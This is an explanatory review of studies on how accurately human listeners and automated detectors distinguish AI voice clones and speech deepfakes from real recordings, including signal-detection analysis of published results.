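# How accurately people detect AI voice clones and speech deepfakes

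## How voices are cloned and how listeners are tested

A speech deepfake is speech that a machine-learning model has generated or altered so that it passes for a recording of a human being. A voice clone is a speech deepfake that imitates a particular real person. Other speech deepfakes copy nobody a listener could name, such as a stock voice from a commercial service reading out a scam script. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, call the two kinds targeted and untargeted. The technology has both benign and criminal uses. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, thinks the term "voice cloning" probably began with researchers who built synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease. As an example of misuse, Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, cite the robocalls that US primary voters received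 in 2024 in an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice.

Researchers test listeners by playing them clips of speech. In some tests, listeners judge whether a human or a machine produced the clip. In others, they judge whether the voice belongs to a certain person. Results from the two kinds of test are mostly not comparable, even though both are given as percentages, partly because the clips are made in different ways and partly because the listeners answer different questions.

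### From a sample of a voice to new speech

Text-to-speech turns written text into spoken audio. According to King, most mature commercial systems do this with a chain of three components. First, a front-end works out what to say. It expands "£1.99" into "one pound ninety nine" and tries to determine whether "read" is in the present or past tense. An acoustic model then predicts how the sentence should sound and usually outputs a compact description of the audio. This is either a mel spectrogram (a chart of the energy in each frequency band over time) or a string of audio tokens (codes for very short stretches of sound). Finally, a waveform generator converts the description into playable audio.

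That chain doesn't determine whose voice comes out, so a cloning system also needs a sample of the target speaker. Some systems pass the sample through a speaker encoder, a neural network that reduces it to a list of numbers, called the speaker embedding, which guides the acoustic model. Many recent systems skip this step and give the acoustic model the sample itself as a prompt. The acoustic model then generates speech much as a chatbot generates text. It takes the prompt and the new sentence as context, predicts one audio token, adds that token to the context and predicts the next, until it predicts that the utterance is over. Because the prompt is in the target's voice, a plausible continuation is in that voice too. Engineers call this zero-shot cloning because the model doesn't change for the new speaker. The slower alternative is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further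 on recordings of the target.

Typical errors in these systems include skipping or repeating a word, stopping too early, adding speech-like noise after the sentence ends, and drifting in accent halfway through. According to King, all synthetic waveforms contain tell-tale artefacts, though not necessarily audible ones. Output also varies at random, so the same text and voice sample give a slightly different clip each time. A listening test therefore measures how well people detect particular clips, and other clips from the same system might have been easier or harder to detect.

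Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. Someone records the sentence, an encoder extracts the words while removing as much of that speaker's identity as it can, and a decoder rebuilds the sentence in the target's voice. Many systems copy the duration of each sound from the recording, so a converted clip can keep the speaker's timing, whereas a text-to-speech system has to generate it. A listener who judges by rhythm therefore has fewer clues. However, identity and content are hard to separate in a speech signal, so traces of the first speaker can remain in the converted clip.

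Around 2019, commercial-quality synthetic speech still required purpose-made studio recordings by a professional voice actor, even with neural systems such as Google's Tacotron 2 (2018). The older systems that these replaced stitched together recorded fragments and needed tens of hours of speech from one speaker. Researchers could already use speaker embeddings to imitate a new speaker from seconds of audio, but Sun and colleagues note that noisy or short samples spoiled the result, and that emotion and intonation came through weakly. Zero-shot systems such as Microsoft's VALL-E (2023) improved on this considerably. Because they are trained on so many other voices, they need only a few seconds of a new one to imitate it closely. King puts the training sets for such models at 10,000 to 100,000 hours, which companies collect automatically from online videos, podcasts and audiobooks.

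Anyone can now buy voice cloning as a service. ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech, accepts as little as ten seconds of audio for an "instant" clone and recommends one to two minutes. Its professional clones take 30 to 180 minutes of recordings and usually three to six hours of fine-tuning. The difference is sometimes audible. In *Voice cloning*, ElevenLabs warns that an instant clone made from calm narration may sound different when the text calls for strong emotion, and says it has trouble with uncommon accents. That fits King's observation that speaker encoders working from very short samples pick up the physical character of a voice but miss things like accent. On 23 September 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* that Google's model clones a voice from 30 seconds of audio after a consent check. Five days later,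 in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) announced a new ElevenLabs model that they say clones voices more authentically and consistently. Listening tests from 2025 or earlier don't show how well people detect clones from either model.

### Three ways to test a listener

In a real-or-fake task, the listener hears one clip and says whether it is human or AI-generated. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran the task as an online game. Each clip had an even chance of being real, and players could replay it before answering. They then saw the right answer, which gave them a chance to learn as they played. Mai and colleagues gave each listener 20 clips, about half of them real, but did not disclose the proportion. They also gave no feedback, reasoning that people who encounter a speech deepfake in real life, such as on a fraudulent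 call, do not know that the voice is fake.

In the paired version, listeners hear two clips and know that exactly one is fake. Mai and colleagues also ran this version, using pairs in which the same sentence was spoken once by a woman and once by a text-to-speech model trained on her recordings. The task is easier because listeners can compare the fake clip with the real one and don't have to decide how odd a voice must sound before they suspect it. Mai and colleagues concede that it is also unrealistic, since a person with a doubtful recording will hardly ever have a genuine one of the same words to compare it with.

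An identity task also uses two clips, but the listener says whether the same person is speaking in both. The question need not mention AI. Barrington, Cooper and Farid used this task in 2025 to test whether people mistake a voice clone for the person it copies. In Sun and colleagues' summary, listeners did so about 80% of the time, and they were right about 60% of the time in a separate real-or-fake task. The 80% is how often listeners were fooled, while the 60% is how often they were right, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A listener's answer in one task doesn't determine their answer in the other, because they can correctly judge that a clip sounds exactly like a colleague and still suspect that a machine made it.

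The terms "miss" and "false alarm" refer to different errors in speaker-matching and real-or-fake tasks. *On Response Bias in the Face Congruency Effect*, a study of how people compare faces, defines a correct "same" response as a hit and a wrong "same" response as a false alarm. Under that definition, a listener who mistakes a clone for the real speaker commits a false alarm. In a real-or-fake task, accepting a clone as human is a miss, and judging a real voice to be fake is a false alarm.

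Even scores from tests with the same design may not be comparable. When listeners rate the naturalness of clips from 1 to 5, King notes, they judge each clip partly against the others in the test, so comparing ratings from different tests means little. The same effect probably influences real-or-fake answers to some degree, since a mediocre fake will sound more human among crude ones. The choice of real clips also affects scores. In some evaluations, listeners have rated synthetic speech as more natural than recorded speech. King says this is probably because the recordings were carelessly prepared, for instance because they were noisy or because sentences were cut clumsily out of longer ones.

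### Hits, false alarms and d'

In the real-or-fake task, the hit rate is the share of synthetic clips that listeners correctly call fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of real clips they wrongly call fake. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. When half the clips are fake, guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50%, even if the guesser favors one answer. For example, someone who always answers "fake" gets every fake clip right and every real clip wrong. With any other mix, the expected accuracy depends on how often the guesser answers "fake". If 80 of 100 clips were fake, always answering "fake" would score 80%.

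Response bias is a tendency to favour one answer, and accuracy mixes it up with the ability to hear a difference. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains the theory with two overlapping bell curves, which can also be applied to voices. Each clip gives the listener some impression of artificiality, usually faint for real clips and stronger for fakes. The curves overlap because some humans sound stilted and some fakes do not. The listener sets a cut-off and calls everything above it fake. Lowering the cut-off catches more fakes but also mislabels more real clips, and it does not change how much the curves overlap.

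Discriminability, written d' and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The unit is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely a bell curve spreads. The formula is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve below which that percentage of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations above the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. Similarly, z(70%) is 0.52, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(85%) is 1.04. A d' of zero means that the listener cannot tell real from synthetic speech at all.

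The table compares two invented listeners, who each hear 100 fakes and 100 real clips. Column c gives a common measure of response bias, calculated by adding the two z values and multiplying the sum by −0.5. Zero means no bias, and a negative number means a bias towards answering "fake".

| | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener A | 70 | 30 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
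| Listener B | 85 | 50 | 67.5% | 1.04 | −0.52 |

A and B hear the difference between real and fake clips about equally well, although A has slightly higher accuracy and B has a much higher hit rate. B catches 15 more fakes than A but also judges 20 more real clips to be fake, so which of them makes the better guard depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Accuracy also depends on the mix of clips. If both heard as well as before and kept their cut-offs on a test with 10 fakes and 90 real clips, A would still score 70%, but B would drop to 53.5%.

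The theory also predicts how much the paired test helps. If a listener picks whichever of the two clips sounds more artificial, the expected share of correct answers is the part of the bell curve below d'/√2. For A that is 77%, seven points higher than on single clips. Mai and colleagues found a larger gap between their two groups, with 70% correct on single clips and 86% on pairs, perhaps because hearing the same sentence twice lets people compare the deliveries word by word.

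Published values of d' are worth checking against the accuracy given with them. For example, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 37.5% and a d' of about zero for 22 people who heard 16 short openings of scam calls, half from human speakers and half from commercial AI voices. These figures are inconsistent. When half the clips are fake, 37.5% accuracy means that the false alarm rate was 25 percentage points higher than the hit rate, which puts d' at about −0.6 or lower. A negative d' suggests that listeners heard a difference but misjudged which voices were human. Their explanations are consistent with this, since many treated pauses and filler words as signs of a human speaker, and the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into the scripts for both. However, the clips came from only two human speakers and two AI voices, so the result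 may depend heavily on those four voices.

One listener's d' on a short test also means very little. Each of those 22 people heard eight fakes, and anyone who caught all eight would have a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual fix, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of fakes, so 8 out of 8 becomes 8.5 out of 9 and z is 1.59. For a listener who caught seven, z would be 0.97. Because a single answer can change d' by more than half a unit, only figures pooled over many people or many clips deserve much weight.

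## Telling real speech from synthetic speech, and whether training helps

In a 2023 experiment by Mai and colleagues, listeners correctly identified 73% of the speech deepfakes but also called 32% of the real clips fake. Across all clips, they were right 70.4% of the time, and nearly a third of the clips they called fake were real. The paper's summary gives only the 73% hit rate, which Sun and colleagues repeat in their survey.

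### What 529 listeners heard

Mai and colleagues recruited 529 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and tested 281 in English and 248 in Mandarin. All the real clips in each language came from one woman reading aloud. The fakes came from VITS, a text-to-speech model already trained on recordings of the same two women. The researchers picked 50 sentences that were not in the training material, because a model may reproduce a sentence it was trained on almost perfectly. Clips lasted between 2 and 11 seconds, and participants could replay them. They rated their confidence in each answer and explained each answer in their own words. Those who scored in the top half earned a £1 bonus.

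About half of the participants judged single clips. They caught 1,841 of 2,522 fakes and wrongly rejected 837 of 2,598 real clips, which gives a d' of about 1.07. Mai and colleagues suspect that some of the false alarms came from wariness, since the briefing had told participants to expect deepfakes. But the wariness can't have been extreme, because listeners answered "fake" 52% of the time and 49% of the clips were fake.

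The other participants took the paired version and picked the fake clip in 85.6% of trials, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.5, assuming no response bias. Someone who answers a suspicious phone call has no second clip for comparison and can only rely on memory of how the supposed caller normally talks.

### Effort, language and the cues people cite

Mai and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy and how often people replayed a clip (−0.05), and only a slight one between the number of right answers and the time spent on the whole test (0.10). People did no better on the twentieth clip than on the first. Mandarin and English listeners performed about equally well. Longer clips helped a little when listeners heard clips in pairs, but had no clear effect when they heard single clips.

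Mild distraction may not make voice clones much harder to detect. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, played 30 people clips of real newsreaders and clones of their voices. A light memory task during the clip did not generally lower accuracy, and people did significantly better when they watched related news footage at the same time. The study was small, and a light memory task is much less demanding than a call from a supposed relative in trouble.

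One reason effort doesn't help may be that people listen for cues that don't distinguish real speech from synthetic speech. In Mai and colleagues' test, listeners who correctly accepted a real English clip mentioned its pauses, tone and intonation, and so did those who wrongly rejected a real clip. English listeners referred more to breathing, and Mandarin listeners to cadence and fluency, but in both languages the explanations for right and wrong answers were much the same. Gohsen and colleagues collected a similar list of cues that listeners reported in several studies: background noise, flat emotion, mispronunciations, odd pauses and missing breaths. Many of these also occur in real recordings, and current systems can generate breaths and filler words.

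### Five labelled examples

Before the test, about half of the participants heard five clips labelled as fake, which they could replay as often as they liked. The rest did a filler task, listing uses for synthetic speech and giving their opinion of it. Mai and colleagues then compared the two groups' scores, weighting each answer by the listener's confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. They treated a confidence of 0 as 50% certainty and a confidence of 9 as 100%, so a listener with a confidence of 7 scored 0.88 for a right answer and 0.12 for a wrong one.

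The five examples raised scores on this scale by 3.8 points. The effect is statistically solid but small, and some of it could come from people being more confident in their right answers rather than getting more answers right.

The paper also reports a figure of 52.3%, which Mai and colleagues describe as slightly above chance. This is the confidence-weighted score that their statistical model predicts for people who had heard the examples and then judged single clips of average length, not the accuracy of trained listeners. A listener who got every answer right but always gave a confidence of 0 would score 50 on this scale. Even so, the figure is strangely low. If listeners were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, 70% accuracy and a score of 52.3 would mean an average confidence of about 1 out of 9. The same calculation for the paired test gives about 8 out of 9.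 Whatever the reason for that gap, the raw counts are the better guide to how often people were right.

Perhaps because of this figure, Bhatti and colleagues write that Mai and colleagues found accuracy that "approaches chance levels across languages". But listeners with a d' above 1 perform well above chance. Mai and colleagues call human detection unreliable because these listeners are still wrong three times in ten.

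### One listener, many listeners and a detector

Mai and colleagues also tested automated detectors on the clips. A detector scores each clip on how fake it seems, and the user chooses the cut-off. To compare detectors without choosing a cut-off, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

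Detectors trained on other recordings of the same two women and on VITS fakes of their voices scored 100% in both languages. Detectors trained on different datasets scored only 25%, which is worse than guessing, because they usually rated the real clip as more artificial than the fake. A user without labelled clips could not tell that the scores were reversed. The detectors used a baseline design from a 2021 competition, so later ones may handle unfamiliar audio better.

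Individual listeners, who presumably didn't know the two women's voices either, scored 74% without the labelled examples and 76% with them. When Mai and colleagues averaged the judgments of everyone in a group who had heard the same clip, the score rose to 96% without the examples and 94% with them. Averaging works because listeners often make different errors, so much of the error cancels out. It also removed the small advantage from training. Mai and colleagues suggest pooled judgments as a stopgap for fact-checkers, who have a recording and some time, unlike someone answering a phone call.

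### Newer voices

Mai and colleagues acknowledge that VITS was already an older system when they ran the experiment. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024, first released as the preprint *As good as chance*), Diel, Lalgi and colleagues analysed 56 papers on all kinds of deepfake and put average accuracy for audio at about 62%, with an uncertainty range from 38% to 83%. Some of that spread comes from how the fakes were made. Gohsen and colleagues reviewed 12 listening studies and note that the choice of synthesis method alone can change average accuracy by up to 20%.

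Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested two products from ElevenLabs in October 2024. They took 40 real speakers from a public collection and made an instant clone of each from about four minutes of recordings. They also generated 40 generic voices that matched the real speakers in gender and accent but did not copy any particular person. Each voice spoke one sentence. One group of 50 British listeners judged the real voices mixed with the generic ones, a second group of 50 judged the real voices mixed with the clones, and a third group of 50 judged all three kinds together.

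The table compares Lavan and colleagues' results with those of Mai and colleagues. Lavan and colleagues report how often listeners answered "human", so the table subtracts their percentages from 100 to show how often listeners did not. The table's d' values are calculated from each group's overall rates and differ slightly from averages of individual listeners' d'.

| Test | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | Accuracy | d' |
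|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues: VITS, single clips | 73% | 32% | 70% | 1.07 |
| Lavan and colleagues: generic voices | 59% | 19% | 70% | 1.11 |
| Lavan and colleagues: clones | 42% | 38% | 52% | 0.10 |
| Lavan and colleagues: generic voices, all kinds mixed | 61% | 28% | 67% | 0.86 |
| Lavan and colleagues: clones, all kinds mixed | 30% | 28% | 51% | 0.06 |

Listeners could barely tell the clones from real people. Averaged over individuals, d' was 0.10 in the group that heard only clones and real voices, which is not reliably different from zero, and 0.13 in the mixed group, which is only just reliably different from zero. The generic voices came from the same company at the same time, and people detected them about as well as Mai and colleagues' listeners had detected VITS. Lavan and colleagues report a d' of 2.93 for the generic voices in the mixed test. This is inconsistent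 with their own percentages, because an unbiased listener with that d' would be right about 93% of the time.

All three groups heard the same real recordings, but listeners judged 81% of them to be human when the fakes were generic voices, 62% when the fakes were clones, and 72% when they heard both kinds of fake. Convincing fakes therefore passed as human and also made people doubt real speakers. Lavan and colleagues point to a similar result in Barrington, Cooper and Farid's *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), where listeners judged only 67% of the real voices to be real.

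Better technology may not explain the whole drop from 70% to 52%, because the two studies also used different methods. Mai and colleagues' listeners heard the same woman's voice, real or synthetic, up to 20 times and could get used to it, whereas Lavan and colleagues used a different speaker for every real clip. They also removed breaths, background noise and silences from all recordings and regenerated clones with audible faults, reasoning that someone trying to deceive people would do the same. This took away several cues that listeners say they rely on, and may have made the real speakers sound less human. The comparison between clones and generic voices is more reliable because both were cleaned in the same way. All the voices belonged to strangers, and Lavan and colleagues think a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well.

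In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played the same clones and recordings to 172 people aged 18 to 30. The listeners did better than chance after hearing four real and four synthetic voices with labels and doing a few practice trials with feedback. This is weak evidence that training helps, because there was no untrained group to compare them with. A sample of 172 can also reveal an advantage too small to be of practical use. Listeners were no more likely to be right about a voice when they felt sure.

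### Teaching cues and retuning the ear

In *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features*, Bhalli, Naqvi and colleagues (2024) tried teaching students what to listen for. Two experts on spoken English had gone through 344 clips and chosen five cues: unusual pitch, misplaced pauses, missing or exaggerated puffs of air on consonants such as "p" and "t", audible breaths, and poor sound quality. Labels for these cues had already made automated detectors more accurate. In this study, 99 students had a 15-to-20-minute lesson on the cues, with practice examples, while 32 others read an article about deepfakes. All judged the same 20 clips a month before and a month after.

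In this study's main comparison, accuracy rose by one percentage point among the students who had the lesson, which is well within chance, and by four points among those who had only read the article. Even so, Sun and colleagues cite the study as evidence that cue training brings modest gains, and Gohsen and colleagues also count it in favour of training. The trained students did answer "unsure" slightly less often. But Bhalli and colleagues found that, of the clips these students had been unsure about, the students later identified 85% of the fakes and only about 20% of the real ones. That looks more like a new habit of answering "fake" than better hearing, and Bhalli and colleagues conclude that the lesson may have made students more sceptical. Sixteen of the 20 clips were fake, so answering "fake" more often would tend to raise a student's score.

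Another approach is to train people by letting them listen to examples, without explanations. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested this on 30 native Mandarin speakers while recording their brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. The researchers cloned three speakers' voices with the open-source system GPT-SoVITS, making one set of clones from short samples alone and another after fine-tuning the system on a recording of each speaker telling a story. Participants judged 297 sentences, a third of them human. They then listened for about 12 minutes to stories in the same voices, labelled "human" or "AI", and judged 297 new sentences.

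| Comparison with human speech | d' before | d' after |
|---|---|---|
| Clones without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuned clones | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Both kinds together | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The gains would take an unbiased listener from about 55% to 57% correct on fine-tuned clones, and from about 60% to 65% on the cruder ones. None was statistically significant after Yang and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. With 30 participants, that doesn't rule out a benefit. For fine-tuned clones, the data are consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain of roughly 0.2 in d'. Response bias changed more clearly, as participants became more inclined to answer "AI". They may simply have noticed during training that two thirds of the voices were synthetic.

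The brain recordings changed more. Yang and colleagues estimated how the EEG signal followed the rise and fall in loudness of each sentence. Before training, they found no difference between responses to human and cloned speech. Afterwards, the responses differed at about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. The brain could have been picking up a real acoustic difference, since the human recordings contained more of the rapid fluctuations in loudness, at about 5 to 12 per second, than either set of clones. Yang and colleagues conclude that hearing adapts to synthetic speech before people can act on the difference. That is plausible, but only one of their three EEG analyses found a difference. The other two did not, including an attempt to predict from the whole pattern of electrodes whether a voice was human. The study also had no group that took the listening test twice without the labelled stories,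 so practice alone might explain some of the change.

None of these treatments lasted more than 20 minutes. Only Ivory and colleagues told listeners whether each answer was right, and only in a few practice trials. People learned from that kind of feedback in the online game that Müller, Pizzi and Williams described in 2022. Nobody practised over days or weeks, or with the voice of a friend or relative. Yang and colleagues tested people on the same voices and system used in training, and Bhalli and colleagues reused their original clips, so even a large improvement might not have carried over to a new cloning system.

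Longer practice can help people spot synthetic images. According to the University of Victoria announcement *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, less than an hour of training raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 30 per cent. Whether similar training would work for voices is an open question. Ivory and colleagues tested the same people on both and found no sign that people who were good at spotting synthetic faces were also good at spotting synthetic voices.

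## Listeners compared with automated detectors, 2021 to 2026

*Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021; published 2022) describes the first version of the online game that Müller and Choong later repeated. Players competed with an automated detector and saw its guess along with the right answer. The analysis covered 472 people, who each played at least ten rounds, for a total of 14,912 rounds.

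The clips came from ASVspoof 2019, a collection that researchers built for a detection competition, with fakes from 13 synthesis systems. The game was more likely to pick fakes from systems that had fooled earlier players. A system that players caught half the time was about 13 times as likely to come up as one they caught 99% of the time. Players therefore heard fewer obvious fakes, which lowered the average hit rate below what an even mix of systems would have given.

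Among people who played at least 20 rounds, accuracy rose from 67% in the first ten rounds to 80% in the next ten, then levelled off. With an even mix of real and fake clips, ten rounds contain only about five fakes, so players had little time to learn the quirks of any one system. They may instead have learned how odd a voice had to be before they should call it fake, or what the real recordings sounded like, since these all came from one collection.

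### How silence gave the answer away

One of the two detectors that Müller, Pizzi and Williams trained was right 95% of the time, compared with 80% for people. They call this detector naive because it exploited a flaw in the ASVspoof 2019 dataset. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, had found that the real recordings in that dataset tend to begin and end with much longer silences than the fakes. Developers usually trim silence from the speech they use to train text-to-speech systems, so the output starts and stops abruptly. A small network that received only the length of the opening silence was right up to 85% of the time.

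Automated detectors also relied on silence. Researchers usually score detectors by the equal error rate, the error rate at the cut-off where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real clips rejected. Guessing gives 50%. When Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues trimmed the silence from ASVspoof 2019 clips, the rate for RawNet2, a neural network that works directly on the sound wave, rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. The rate for another network, trained on untrimmed clips and tested on trimmed ones, rose from 7% to 35%. Trimming may have removed some legitimate evidence, because recorded silence contains faint room noise that a synthesiser may not reproduce well. But the length of a silence merely reflects how someone prepared the clip, and anyone passing off a fake could add a pause.

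The game's other detector, RawNet2 with silence removed from the audio, had low accuracy on the same systems as the players. Both were right only about 50 to 60% of the time on two advanced text-to-speech systems, built on Tacotron 2 and WaveNet, and more than 95% of the time on three others. Across systems, their accuracy differed by about ten percentage points on average. One system was difficult for the detector but not for the players. Its developers had trained it against a second network that detected synthetic audio, which may have removed traces that detectors use while leaving ones that people can hear.

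### The 2026 game and its baselines

Müller and Choong ran the game again in 2025 and 2026 with 138 synthesis systems and collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players. Overall accuracy was 68.7%. Players caught 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services such as ElevenLabs and Resemble AI, and 65.9% of those from models that generate speech token by token. They caught more of the fakes from older designs such as Tacotron 2 (75.4%).

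Müller and Choong give the players' accuracy in the 2021 game as 72.8%, not 80%. The lower figure appears to cover every round, while 80% is the level that players reached with practice. That explains only part of the gap, because the first ten rounds made up 32% of all rounds, and 67% accuracy there and 80% afterwards would average 76%. The rest may come from people who stopped before round 20, whom the learning figures leave out. Or 80% may be an average in which every system counts equally, whereas players heard the hard ones more often. Neither paper explains the difference, but 72.8% is the right figure to compare with 68.7%.

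The detector's 2021 baseline is less reliable. Müller and Choong report detector accuracy of 95.5% for 2021 and 94.5% for 2026, and conclude that the detector stayed more than 20 points ahead of people. The 95.5% matches the naive detector, which could use the silences as a shortcut. Without the silences, RawNet2 had an equal error rate of 15.5% on the same collection, or roughly 84% accuracy, and would have done worse on the game's harder mix. So the two games don't show that a good detector has held steady since 2021, when a detector without the shortcut was not far ahead of people.

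The 2026 detector is a different system that joins Wav2Vec 2.0, a network that learned general features of speech from large amounts of unlabelled audio, to a classifier called AASIST. Its accuracy fell to 83.7% on the token-by-token models and 84.7% on diffusion models, which build speech by gradually removing noise. Müller and Choong trained it on a mix of public and internal data but do not list the speech systems included, so its 94.5% accuracy may partly reflect training on voices like those in the game.

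### Have listeners become more sceptical?

Players' accuracy on fakes hardly changed between the two games, but their accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong call this a skepticism shift, meaning that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but trust real speech less. To test this interpretation, the table gives the sensitivity measure d' and the bias measure c, both calculated from the pooled rates. The last row shows the results expected if players had told real from fake as well as in 2021 and had only become more suspicious.

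| | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 game | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| 2026 game | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| 2021 hearing, 2026 false alarm rate | 80% | 35.9% | 1.21 | −0.25 |

Players had become slightly readier to answer "fake". If they had still been as good at telling real clips from fakes, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes. They caught 71%, about the same as before, because the fakes had also become harder to detect. For the commercial services alone, d' was about 0.65.

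The game itself may have caused even the small change in bias. Each clip was supposed to have an even chance of being real, but the players' accuracy rates for real and fake clips give the overall accuracy of 68.7% only if about 65% of the judged clips were fake. Fakes also account for 75 of the first 100 judgments in the released data, *human perception audio deepfake 2026* (2026). Because players saw the right answer each time, they could have noticed that most clips were fake and started answering "fake" more often. A listener with a d' of 0.92 who knew the mix and wanted as many right answers as possible would set c at about −0.67, a much stronger bias than the players' −0.10.

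The real clips had changed too. In 2021 they came from ASVspoof 2019. In 2026 they came from its successor ASVspoof 5, one woman's audiobook readings and a collection of public figures' voices taken from online video. Background noise or heavy compression in such clips can make a real voice sound artificial, even to someone whose attitude to recordings hasn't changed. Müller and Choong did not play the 2021 clips to new players, which would have shown whether the drop came from different clips or less trusting players. Better fakes may also have contributed, since listeners in Lavan and colleagues' study doubted real voices more when the fakes around them were convincing. The drop of 8.6 points over four years therefore needn't mean that the public has lost trust in recorded speech.

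Players also chose to take part, and some may have played both times. Müller lists affiliations with the research institute Fraunhofer AISEC and with Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices and a detector. The game included Resemble AI's voices. The company therefore has an interest in the comparison, though others can check it using the released individual judgments.

### Practice, age, language and IT skill

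Feedback helped less in 2026 than in 2021. Players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds, and those who had gone past 15 rounds were right 71% of the time. Accuracy stopped rising after about 20 rounds. Part of the gain may have come from weaker players quitting sooner rather than from learning, since only 136 players were left by round 50. Players also had fewer consistent patterns to learn than in 2021, because the fakes came from 138 systems and the real clips from several collections.

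The two games gave different results on who detects fakes best. In 2021, native English speakers did slightly better than others, and accuracy declined with age. Müller, Pizzi and Williams suggest that younger people are more used to digital audio, or that older people hear less of the high frequencies that often reveal synthetic speech. In 2026, neither language nor age made a clear difference, but the age comparison covered only people from 18 to 49. Self-rated IT skill had no effect in 2021. In 2026, people who gave themselves the top rating had a median accuracy of 72%, compared with about 67% for everyone else. This small difference appeared in only one game, so it is not a basis for choosing who should screen recordings.

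### People and detectors make different mistakes

In the 2021 game, people and detectors had trouble with the same synthesis systems. In *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024) compared people's answers with detectors' answers clip by clip and found that the two groups often failed on different clips. They recruited 1,212 native English speakers in the United States, who wore headphones and each judged 20 clips from one of three public collections. The survey asked whether a clip was "computer generated" and avoided the word "deepfake". Participants got no feedback and did no better on later clips than on earlier ones.

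Average individual accuracy was 65%, 71% and 81% on the three collections, so the choice of clips alone changed accuracy by up to 16 points. Warren and colleagues then took a majority vote of the three people who had heard each clip. They compared these votes with the average performance of four detectors, which they had trained separately on each collection. The table gives the results for 3,400 clips from ASVspoof 2021, half of them fake, with d' and c again calculated from the counts.

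| | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three listeners, majority vote | 67% | 15% | 76% | 1.51 | 0.30 |
| Average of four detectors | 84% | 28% | 78% | 1.56 | −0.21 |

Warren and colleagues conclude that people tend to miss fakes, while detectors tend to reject real speech. The near-identical d' values suggest that much of this difference comes from the cut-off, which a detector's owner can change. The listeners' tendency to answer "human" can also change, since players in the 2026 game leaned slightly the other way. A single listener would have done worse than the vote of three listeners.

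The overlap in errors is more informative, because the cut-off does not explain it. People and detectors both failed on 214 of the 3,400 clips, compared with about 160 if their errors had been unrelated. Knowing that people got a clip wrong is therefore little help in predicting whether the detectors did. This study and the 2021 game are compatible, although Sun and colleagues present them as reaching different conclusions. A synthesis system can be hard for both people and machines to detect on average even if they get different clips wrong.

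The listeners' explanations suggest why they made mistakes. Several did not believe that a computer could produce a convincing accent or a speech disorder, and many took breathing as a sign that a voice was human. When listeners mentioned breathing or other signs of a living speaker in a fake clip, they were wrong more often than right. But they also caught some fakes that detectors missed, by noticing a robotic sound or poor recording quality. Combining listeners and detectors could therefore help, and Müller and Choong propose sending clips to a person when the detector is unsure. Neither study tested such a combination.

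On the collection of celebrity voices, people scored 86% and the detectors 74%. All the fakes in that collection came from one early cloning tool, and listeners may have known some of the voices. Most of the detectors in the comparison were also standard baselines from 2021 or earlier, so Warren and colleagues' results are better evidence of the kinds of error than of how people compare with the best detectors of 2026.

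### Unfamiliar voices

Mai and colleagues' detectors failed on clips unlike their training material, and larger tests show the same weakness. Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) ran 15 detectors on 14 collections in *Speech DF Arena*. One had the same basic design as the detector in the 2026 game, but its developers had trained it only on ASVspoof 2019. Its equal error rate was 0.22% on that collection's test clips, 11% on voices of public figures from the internet and 46%, little better than guessing, on a collection with newer text-to-speech systems.

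Commercial detectors did better, though not always well. When Dowerah and colleagues pooled all 14 collections and applied a single cut-off, Resemble AI's detector had an equal error rate of 12.4%, and Whispeak's, the best of the three commercial entries, had 3.0%. By July 2026, *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reported 1.5% on the same pool for a detector of ordinary design trained only on open-source data. Its developers credit the variety of their training clips, which they altered in many ways to imitate difficult conditions. This is a large improvement in under a year, but the 14 collections are public and no longer new, so developers can prepare for the kinds of fake they contain.

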